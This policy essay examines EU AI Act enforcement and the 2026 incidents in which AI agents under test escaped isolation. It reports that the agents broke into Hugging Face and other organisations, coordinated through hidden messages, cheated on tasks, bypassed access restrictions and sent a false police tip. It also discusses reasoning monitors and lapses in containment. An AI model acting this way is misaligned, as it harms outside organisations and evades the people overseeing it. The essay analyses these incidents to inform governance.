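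Anthropic can fairly answer that nobody knows how to prove a frontier model safe. It wrote in June that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that withdrawing models over every narrow jailbreak would halt all new releases. Legislators could choose a standard in between, such as a short suspension on reasonable suspicion, followed by a hearing where the government must produce its evidence. Under that standard, the government would have had to explain itself within days in the Fable case.

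## The European Union in 2026: new powers and AI agents that left their test environments

The European Union already has the kind of law Congress is still debating. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission investigate the companies behind general-purpose AI models, fine them and restrict their products. Twelve days before those powers took effect, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into another company's systems. The Commission's response is an early test of how quickly a governance institution can deal with an incident inside a frontier laboratory.

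### What the Commission can do

The Act's rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. They are strictest for the most capable models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce risks that could affect the EU as a whole, protect them against intruders and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises this and can now go through several steps:

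- It can demand documents and information.
- If these are not enough, or if it suspects a risk to the EU as a whole, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
- It can require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- It can fine the provider. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

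The 3% limit is higher than the €15 million limit for any company with an annual turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. It could also ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine, whereas an American company that receives an export-control letter has no clear way to appeal.

The powers over general-purpose models took effect on time, but other parts of the Act are late. Rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, were also due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Commission's main reason was that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. Chatham House, the British foreign affairs institute, sees a wider European retreat from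 safety towards competitiveness, which it attributes to industry pressure, fear of American retaliation and worry about growth.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, running them on isolated virtual computers without their usual safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to the test. Agents that should have worked separately left one another messages and divided up the work. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of this. Some agents read the messages and refused to take part.

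OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour partly to training that had rewarded cheating and partly to impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The missing safeguards also mattered. In later tests of this kind, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for the public version of ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to attack other systems more than a hundredfold.

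The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that within two days the company had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left them connected to the internet. The models entered the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case they reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as severe.

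Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had apparently believed everything they attacked was simulated. In September, after running experiments, it concluded that the models had been misaligned. They had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. When researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the record with clearer signs that its targets were real, it mostly kept going and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

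Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar accident when it tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on, as was then its normal practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its own report on 4 August and no longer gives models internet access by default.

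In October Anthropic described milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or a permission code, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. American federal, state and local agencies ran some of the sites involved. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and informed each agency.

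One of those cases, a small incident, went unreported for more than two months. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, and the model sent a false tip to a police site about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The site had marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

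### From the incidents to the Commission's questions

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacks a real target |
| April | Earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic later finds in its July search |
| 26 May | OpenAI's agents first reach the internet without permission |
| 10–12 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 18 July | Claude sends the false tip to the Philadelphia police |
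| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the Hugging Face break-in |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident |
| 7 October | Anthropic informs the Philadelphia police |
| 9 October | The Commission confirms its first formal requests for information |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans formal investigations |

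Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, confirmed the requests in remarks to the Act's scientific advisers. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests cover security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape, as well as outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) identifies them as OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient.

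*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisations in the EU.

The Commission therefore took 80 days from OpenAI's disclosure to confirm its first formal questions, and after 136 days it had not opened an investigation. In that time the three leading American developers released at least six frontier models, about one every 23 days: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Neon. Google at first released Carbon only to selected users. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*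 (2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, counts four models released by Google alone in seven weeks.

This is quick by the Commission's usual standards. It opened an investigation of the social network X under another digital law in December 2023 and imposed a fine two years later. An AI case that took as long would end around the start of 2029, after roughly 30 more frontier releases at the recent pace. But the Commission can ask questions and demand precautions before a case ends, and a fine for poor containment would still matter to a company that had replaced the models involved. So the number of new models is a better measure of the pacing problem than of the danger. By December the newest models might be safer than the ones that escaped, as Anthropic's simulations suggest, or they might be more capable of escaping.

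### Does the Act cover a laboratory's own tests?

The Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider puts it on the market. According to Constantin, lawyers say this exemption puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority because they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

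The Act's wording partly supports each side. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the agents did reach the real world. But the Act's definition of such testing describes a planned trial of a product outside the laboratory, which an accidental escape hardly resembles. The Commission has a better argument in the duty to reduce risks. That duty covers risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use, and the word "development" would mean little if everything before release were exempt.

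The answer may also vary by model. OpenAI's case for the exemption is strongest for the research model that led the break-in at Hugging Face, which was never on the market. But the agents also included copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just begun to release widely, and customers had been using Claude Haiku 4.5 for months before it sent the false tip. Timing also makes the Commission's task harder, because the break-ins at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's three organisations happened before the power to fine took effect on 2 August, although the Act's duties already applied. Officials may find it easier to show that a company's precautions were still inadequate in the autumn.

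Legislators had good reasons for the exemption, which spares universities and small companies a lot of paperwork and lets developers look for dangerous abilities by running models without safeguards. Heavy penalties for accidents might lead companies to test less or describe their results more vaguely. But a company's most capable model is usually one it has not released. If the lawyers are right, a developer could keep such a model unreleased indefinitely, use it for research and stay outside the law even if the model attacked others. A narrower rule could leave tests unregulated but require companies to report every case in which a model under test reaches a system outside the laboratory.

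### Where the two risks meet

People could stop the agents once they noticed them, so none of the incidents was a full loss of control. The incidents would count as "deviation", the mildest level on Stix and colleagues' scale. They still show how a technical fault and weak oversight can combine.

The evidence for a technical fault is good. Both companies found that their models cheated and took risks to finish a task, though Anthropic had first offered a more flattering explanation. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 flawed exercises it could pass by cheating. In later simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic's ordinary models misbehaved less in the same simulations.

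There is also clear evidence that poor oversight inside the companies let the incidents grow. An OpenAI team saw unauthorised internet access in late May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know what it meant. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic did not notice the January attack for about seven months, and the first two organisations it reached about the other attacks had not noticed them either. Hugging Face's staff, however, detected and stopped the intrusion themselves, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged.

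It is harder to show that a public institution would have done better. The delay before outsiders learn of an incident has two parts:

total delay = time until the company notices + time until it tells others

At OpenAI, 54 days passed between the agents' first unauthorised internet access and the security alert that led to the discovery. The company told the public two days after the alert. A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened only the two-day gap. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, gives companies 15 days to report critical safety incidents, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody died or was hurt in these cases.

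A duty to report near misses might have helped more. If OpenAI had been required to report the May incident within 15 days, a regulator could have warned other laboratories around 10 June, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic needed only two days to find its first three incidents once it knew what to look for. A warning in June would have been too late to prevent the attacks in January and April, and it assumes that the OpenAI team would have recognised that what it saw was reportable. An inspector could have addressed the longer part of the delay by asking, before the tests began, which tests the monitoring software covered.

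Outside scrutiny would also have guarded against honest mistakes in the companies' accounts. A regulator that accepted Anthropic's July explanation would have focused on network settings and overlooked the models' behaviour. Both companies have since brought in METR to investigate, but they did so voluntarily. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, urging OpenAI in July to share far more so that others could learn from the incident. The full report appeared 36 days after the first disclosure, on a date OpenAI chose.

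Sceptics can point out that much of the remedy is ordinary engineering. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if someone had cut off the internet connection as intended, and that doesn't require a treaty or regulator. The British institute's accident shows that public testers can make mistakes too. The AI Office may also struggle to check the engineering. Chatham House writes that regulators lack the computing power and staff to evaluate frontier models independently. It puts the EU's allocation for implementing and enforcing the whole AI Act at €1 billion, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion in 2026.

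The known harm was a tiny fraction of $100 billion. The possible harm is larger, since OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon, and their users may not have monitoring software or a security team. The incidents therefore support the view that weak oversight is a risk factor for loss of control. They do not show how much of the danger comes from weak oversight, because better-aligned models might have stayed in their test environments even without monitoring.

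### Do institutions follow crises?

A common reply to worries about missing institutions is that a shock will produce them. In a 2026 analysis, Chatham House argues that binding global rules on AI are close to impossible for now, partly because of rivalry between the United States and China. It expects this to change only when the consequences of inaction become too severe, since a crisis shortens debates and weakens vetoes. Its examples are the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, which led to international safety rules, and the 2008 financial crisis, which led to stricter rules for banks.

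Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says the chief executive of a leading AI company expects governments to act only after a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" (quoted in Gardels, *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*). The executive considers this the best case, because the alternative is that governments wait for a larger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe.

Chernobyl supports the argument up to a point. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours, and workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days after the accident. Within five months, governments had adopted a treaty obliging countries to report such accidents quickly. They acted quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had drawn up guidelines on the subject the year before. Governments did not adopt a treaty on the safety of the reactors themselves until 1994,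 and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports, without penalties. Belarus, the country with the most fallout, estimated its losses over 30 years at $235 billion, so both treaties followed an accident that was itself a catastrophe by the financial threshold used here.

Chatham House chose two crises that led to new rules, but other cases went differently. The bombing of Hiroshima did not lead to international control of atomic energy. After the near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management in 1998, Congress stopped a regulator from acting on derivatives. COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts, but governments did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and they postponed the most disputed part, on sharing pathogens and vaccines. The ozone treaty and the AI Act both came before any mass harm. A crisis is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for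 creating a new institution. It seems to help most when the main powers already want roughly the same thing and someone has a workable plan.

The summer of 2026 fits this pattern on a small scale. The companies changed their practices within weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training and now expects staff to halt an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Anthropic paused some tests and set conditions for the outside firms that run them. It also called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down, which no company can create alone. The Commission could demand answers because legislators had given it that power two years earlier. Chatham House reaches a compatible conclusion, that crises often produce some kind of governance but its quality depends heavily on preparation.

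Waiting for a crisis is also a gamble on how many crises it will take. Suppose each serious AI accident has a 10% chance of being irreversible, an invented figure, and governments act only after *k* of them. Then

chance of an irreversible accident before governments act = 1 − 0.9ᵏ

The chance is 10% if one accident is enough and 27% if it takes three. The nuclear industry needed more than one accident. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to American reforms, but a binding international duty to report accidents came only after Chernobyl.

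## How the two risks are presented and how attention is divided

Governments rarely act before a disaster unless somebody has persuaded them, or their voters, that one is coming. People who fear loss of control have tried to do this with short, frightening public warnings, while people who fear institutional failure have mostly relied on reports and speeches. The two groups want many of the same laws, but they compete for news coverage, donors and staff.

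### Warnings about AI escaping control

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of prominent people signed it, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), and they included the heads of leading AI companies. The statement was short enough that people could sign it even if they disagreed about how AI might kill everyone, whose fault it would be and what to do about it.

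By the autumn of 2026, warnings about AI had become accusations against the companies building it. TheWrap reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, he also said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer, published the essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

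On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued in San Francisco to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' leaders.

### Warnings about institutions

Bengio is also a leading voice on the other risk. With the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, he chairs a scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly created in 2025. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), released on 1 July, describes an "evidence dilemma", which restates Collingridge's dilemma for lawmakers. Officials need evidence before they make big decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to decide.

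The panel found more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to codes of ethics, and wrote that hardly anyone measures whether they work. It also warned that no reliable method exists for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, so its report covers both risks.

At the launch, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told governments "Do not wait" and warned that they and their citizens will lose influence over the result if AI keeps developing without shared rules (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026).

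On 27 September the New York Times reported, after more than 20 interviews, that AI had opened one of the widest gaps ever between technology and policymaking. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the article, which quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge saying that "there are no adults in this room". A bipartisan bill to require safety testing had been waiting in Congress since April, and the chairman of the responsible House committee did not expect a vote on AI legislation until the following year.

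Karen Kornbluh, a former American ambassador to the OECD, is angrier. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026), she accuses the Trump administration of promising the industry impunity and points out that it has renamed the federal testing centre twice.

| Message | Whom it blames | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nobody | Global priority for reducing the risk |
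| UN panel's report, July 2026 | Nobody in particular | Nothing, by design |
| Guterres's speech, July 2026 | Governments that wait | Shared rules |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Regulation at home and abroad, slower development |
| New York Times report, September 2026 | Hesitant governments | Nothing, since it is a news report |
| Bengio's essay, October 2026 | Frontier companies | Departure of safety-minded staff |
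| Lawsuit, November 2026 | Five AI developers | A court order against further development |
| Kornbluh's essay, November 2026 | The Trump administration | Faster democratic control |

The recent warnings about loss of control blame particular companies and propose something concrete, such as a halt. Most of the warnings about institutions blame the slowness of nearly 200 governments, and the remedy they propose, "shared rules", could mean almost anything. Kornbluh's essay, the most partisan of the eight, is the exception.

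The demands overlap more than the tone suggests. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet that dismisses the alarm as hysteria, describes Coxon as wanting government regulation at home and internationally, which would require regulators and a treaty. The lawsuit asks a judge to do what no American agency has clear authority to do. Of the recent demands about loss of control, only Bengio's could succeed without any public institution. TheWrap's columnist responded to Coxon's resignation by arguing that oversight mattered more than the debate over whether AI will kill everyone. Kornbluh instead opens with reports of AI slipping out of human control and uses them to argue for better government.

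### What the UN panel and the Global Dialogue can do

The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries and serve in a personal capacity. They can publish an annual report and shorter briefs on urgent issues. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). Such reports are useful to the many governments that have nobody able to assess a frontier model. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance.

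The panel may not cover military AI, although governments have strong reasons to race one another there, and it does not recommend policies. It has no power to inspect companies, and it complains that even government experts mostly see only the test data that developers choose to share.

At the launch, the day after the American government lifted its controls on Anthropic's Fable, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not said whether an international body should examine new models before their release. According to the United Nations transcript, Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa added that recommendations would come the following week, at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva.

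The Dialogue is an annual meeting open to every UN member. The first was held on 6 and 7 July, and the second will be in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. Governments can use the meeting to compare their rules and look for partners, but not to license models or penalise developers, and any country can ignore its conclusions. In September President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI. The panel estimates that 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States, so rules that the US government refused to apply at home would cover at most a quarter of that computing power.

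The panel can help detect a danger and the Dialogue can discuss it, but neither can enforce a decision, so neither is a governance institution in the sense used here. The ozone treaty required its members to review their limits in light of each scientific assessment, but the AI panel has no treaty to which its findings could apply.

Separating science from politics can still bring results later. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and governments signed a climate convention two years later. But global emissions kept rising for decades, and the AI panel argues that decades may not be available. Ressa said at the launch that the panel's figures ran only to May, which in this field already felt like a while ago.

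### Do slow risks get less attention?

Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer who was then a doctoral student at University College London, has an explanation for why some dangers get so much more attention than others. Kuhlemann (2018), in *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit*, divides catastrophic risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones. The writer Nathaniel Cooke has summarised the differences:

- A sexy risk belongs to a clear academic field, strikes within hours or a few years, and has advanced technology as its cause or its cure. Asteroid strikes and a hostile AI takeover are examples.
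- An unsexy risk cuts across many fields and builds up gradually, so that people slowly change their idea of what is normal. It comes mainly from human behaviour, and reducing it may require large social changes.

In her talk *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks*, Kuhlemann (2018) argued that "sexy" risks get more resources and air time, while people neglect "unsexy" ones, play them down or describe them as something else. She thinks this is not necessarily rational, because some unsexy risks may be far more urgent.

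Institutional failure fits her description of an unsexy risk very well, because lawyers, economists and political scientists each study a part of it, and there is no single day on which a regulator falls too far behind. Gradual disempowerment fits even better. Her account also explains some of the news coverage, since a researcher who resigns over human extinction is easier to report on than a bill that has been in committee since April.

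The evidence fits the prediction about attention much less well. Hung and colleagues found that American federal documents mention governance failure far more often than misalignment. More of the expert survey's panellists also specialised in governance failure than in misalignment. The theory also has trouble outside AI. Cooke gives climate change as an example of an unsexy risk, yet the world now invests well over a trillion dollars a year to address it.

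Kuhlemann's argument also depends on an independent measure of how large each risk is, since people who neglect a danger because it is small are not making a mistake. Her main example is human overpopulation, which she considers the most neglected global catastrophic risk. But UN demographers expect the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline, so many readers will think the lack of alarm is justified. Anyone who uses her theory to explain the neglect of AI governance must first show that weak governance causes a lot of harm.

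Cooke writes that disaster specialists separate the hazard, such as an earthquake, from the vulnerability, such as badly built houses, while the popular media usually call the hazard itself "the risk". This habit may explain the headlines more simply. It would lead the media to call a rogue AI system the risk and treat the lack of an inspector who might have caught it as background.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

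Some critics argue that the problem is more serious than biased coverage, because stories about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Nature* made this charge in a 2023 editorial, and *Big bang, low bar*, a later article on risk assessment, quotes it as urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They trace the idea of out-of-control machines to 1990s science fiction and call its continuing influence a scandal. But the origin of an idea doesn't determine whether it is true, and in 2026 real AI agents did break out of their test environments.

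Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about distraction in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. All participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British.

Researchers asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that the stories would differ only in content. One group of participants read five items about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

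The frightening headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. In the first experiment, they raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7% of the scale's range. In the third experiment, the rating rose by 0.25 points.

Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, it rose slightly, by 0.18 points. Only one result supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. That result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance after correction for the many comparisons, and the third experiment, with 4,800 participants, did not reproduce it. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

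These results are good evidence against the simple charge that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias, but they are weaker evidence about politics. Participants read five short items and answered straight away, whereas the public has heard such warnings for years. The experiments also measured the opinions of ordinary people, but legislators with little time for AI may have to choose between topics. Hoes and Gilardi did not include failing institutions among the harms, so their work does not show whether extinction stories increase or reduce concern about them.

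### Which message moves people?

Campaigners want to know what makes people act, which is a different question from what worries them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. The average person saw every message about three times.

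Jobs and children ranked highest, and existential risk ranked last. It reached fourth only among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the low ranking to people avoiding thoughts of death, underestimating how fast exponential growth builds up, and responding more to dangers they can connect with their own lives.

The method only ranks messages, so it cannot show whether any of them would get someone to sign a petition. The ranking also hides a drawback of messages about jobs. Focus group participants cared deeply about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility rather than a matter for politics. The test took place almost a year before Coxon resigned, and a warning from someone who has just given up a job at Anthropic may persuade people more than an anonymous sentence in a survey.

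None of the six themes was the failure of institutions, so the test did not measure how well such a message would do. The same paper reports that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero while American and European leaders held summits and scientists signed open letters. Searches rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT. Interest in rules seems to have followed a death that parents could imagine in their own family. A message about institutions might therefore work best if it began with a victim and then explained which official could have helped. Researchers could test this by adding three such messages to the existing 18.

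### Money and staff

People may be able to attend to several dangers at once, but a researcher can hold only one full-time job. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Stephen McAleese estimated how many people work full time on making advanced AI safe. He counted technical research separately from other work, which is mainly policy research and advocacy.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
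|---|---|---|
| Technical safety work | about 300 | about 600 |
| Non-technical safety work | about 100 | about 500 |

These figures are rough and depend on which organisations one counts. If they are approximately right, technical work had three times as many people as policy work in 2022, but only slightly more people than policy work in 2025.

Few of the 500 have any public authority. The European Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people, according to the New York Times figures that Parekh repeats. For comparison, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had nearly 3,000 employees in 2024. An AI safety unit may not need that many, since there are far fewer frontier AI developers in the world than reactors and hospitals using radioactive material in America. But the unit's 40 people must keep up with several companies that release new models every few weeks.

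Spending is harder to compare, because AI companies do not publish what they spend on safety research. Open Philanthropy, then the largest charitable funder in the field, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a call for proposals in early 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute had a budget of around £66 million a year. That budget counts partly toward each side of the comparison, because the institute tests models for the government and funds alignment research.

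### Where should the next person go?

Many donors and career advisers choose between problems by asking about scale, neglect and tractability. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours popularised a way of multiplying the three. Adapted to staff, it reads:

value of one more person = (harm avoided by solving 1% of the problem) × (% of the problem solved by 1% more staff) × (% by which one person increases the staff)

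The last factor measures neglect. By McAleese's figures, one more person in 2022 would have increased the technical field by 0.33% and the policy field by 1%, a threefold advantage for policy. By 2025 the figures were 0.17% and 0.2%, and the advantage had shrunk to 1.2 times. The argument that governance deserves more effort because few people work on it was therefore much stronger in 2022.

The two problems are also hard to rank by scale, since the experts in the Delphi survey gave them similar chances of causing a catastrophe. The choice between them therefore depends mainly on tractability, and the evidence on that is mixed. In simulations of Claude Mythos 5's earlier break-ins, Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 did, so technical work can produce results within months. Progress on laws is slower and less certain. The testing bill has been waiting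 since April, and Representative Ted Lieu could not find enough support for the kill-switch bill he introduced after the Hugging Face break-in.

A low chance of success is not a decisive objection, because an institution can be worth a great deal if it does come into being. Suppose a campaign costs $10 million and has a 2% chance of creating an inspectorate, which would then lower the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point. The expected benefit is

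0.02 × 0.01 × $100 billion = $20 million

That is twice the cost. If the campaign has only a 0.5% chance of success, the expected benefit is $5 million and the money would be better spent elsewhere. These numbers are invented, and in practice nobody knows whether a campaign's chance of success is 2% or 0.5%.

*Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, an essay on the EA Forum, objects to rating problems separately because this overlooks dangers that arise from connections between them. That criticism applies here, because inspectors are more useful once researchers have invented good tests, which do little unless someone has the power to demand them. Ranking the two fields is therefore less informative than finding which one is currently holding the other back.

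Brookings argued in July 2025 that policymakers and researchers should devote most of their effort to harms more urgent than existential risk from AI, since resources are limited and general intelligence seemed remote. It saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician. That claim now looks outdated. Kornbluh cites a METR finding that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI does more of the work. Resources are still limited, but the assumption that there was plenty of time no longer holds.

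### Is "institutions" too broad a cause?

A donor can fund an experiment on deceptive AI models and read the results a year later. But "better institutions" could mean anything from school reform to a world government, so a sceptic may reasonably ask what the donor would be funding. This breadth also makes it impossible to measure how neglected the field is. It employs millions of people, and so is not neglected, if it includes every civil servant and judge, but it employs at most a few hundred if it includes only officials who examine frontier models.

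Defenders reply that funders can support specific measures, such as hiring 20 more examiners for the Commission's AI safety unit or lobbying for a duty to report near misses, rather than "institutions" in general. One additional person enlarges a unit of 40 by 2.5%, more than ten times the proportional increase from joining the policy field as a whole. This comparison favours the unit because it ignores that the unit solves only part of the problem, but the unit's officials also have legal powers that a think tank lacks.

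The economist James Broughel doubts that more staff or better tools would help by themselves. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), he argues that if an agency's incentives stay the same, extra capacity may produce better-looking justifications instead of better decisions. He wants reforms that hold agencies accountable for outcomes. The UN panel similarly complains that some existing instruments measure only their inputs.

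Outcomes are hard to measure when the aim is to prevent something rare, because a year without a catastrophe proves very little. But tests can measure failures before a catastrophe happens, as one did in airport security. In 2015 a leak revealed that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried fake weapons or explosives through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The agency that ran the checkpoints had a budget of more than $7 billion, so Broughel is right that money does not guarantee competence.

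Public bodies can do the same with AI. Kornbluh reports that investigators from the Government Accountability Office recently posed as attackers and asked four leading chatbots for help. They got usable plans for attacking the power grid and setting off a bomb, each in less than 12 hours. With a company's consent, an inspectorate could also have a harmless program open an unauthorised internet connection from a test environment, and record how long staff took to notice and report it. OpenAI took 54 days in the real case. If response times did not fall after a few years of inspections, donors and legislators would have reason to fund something else.

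This works for inspectors and reporting rules, which can be tested many times. A treaty between the United States and China would be far harder to evaluate, since there would be only one and nobody could observe what the two countries would have done without it.
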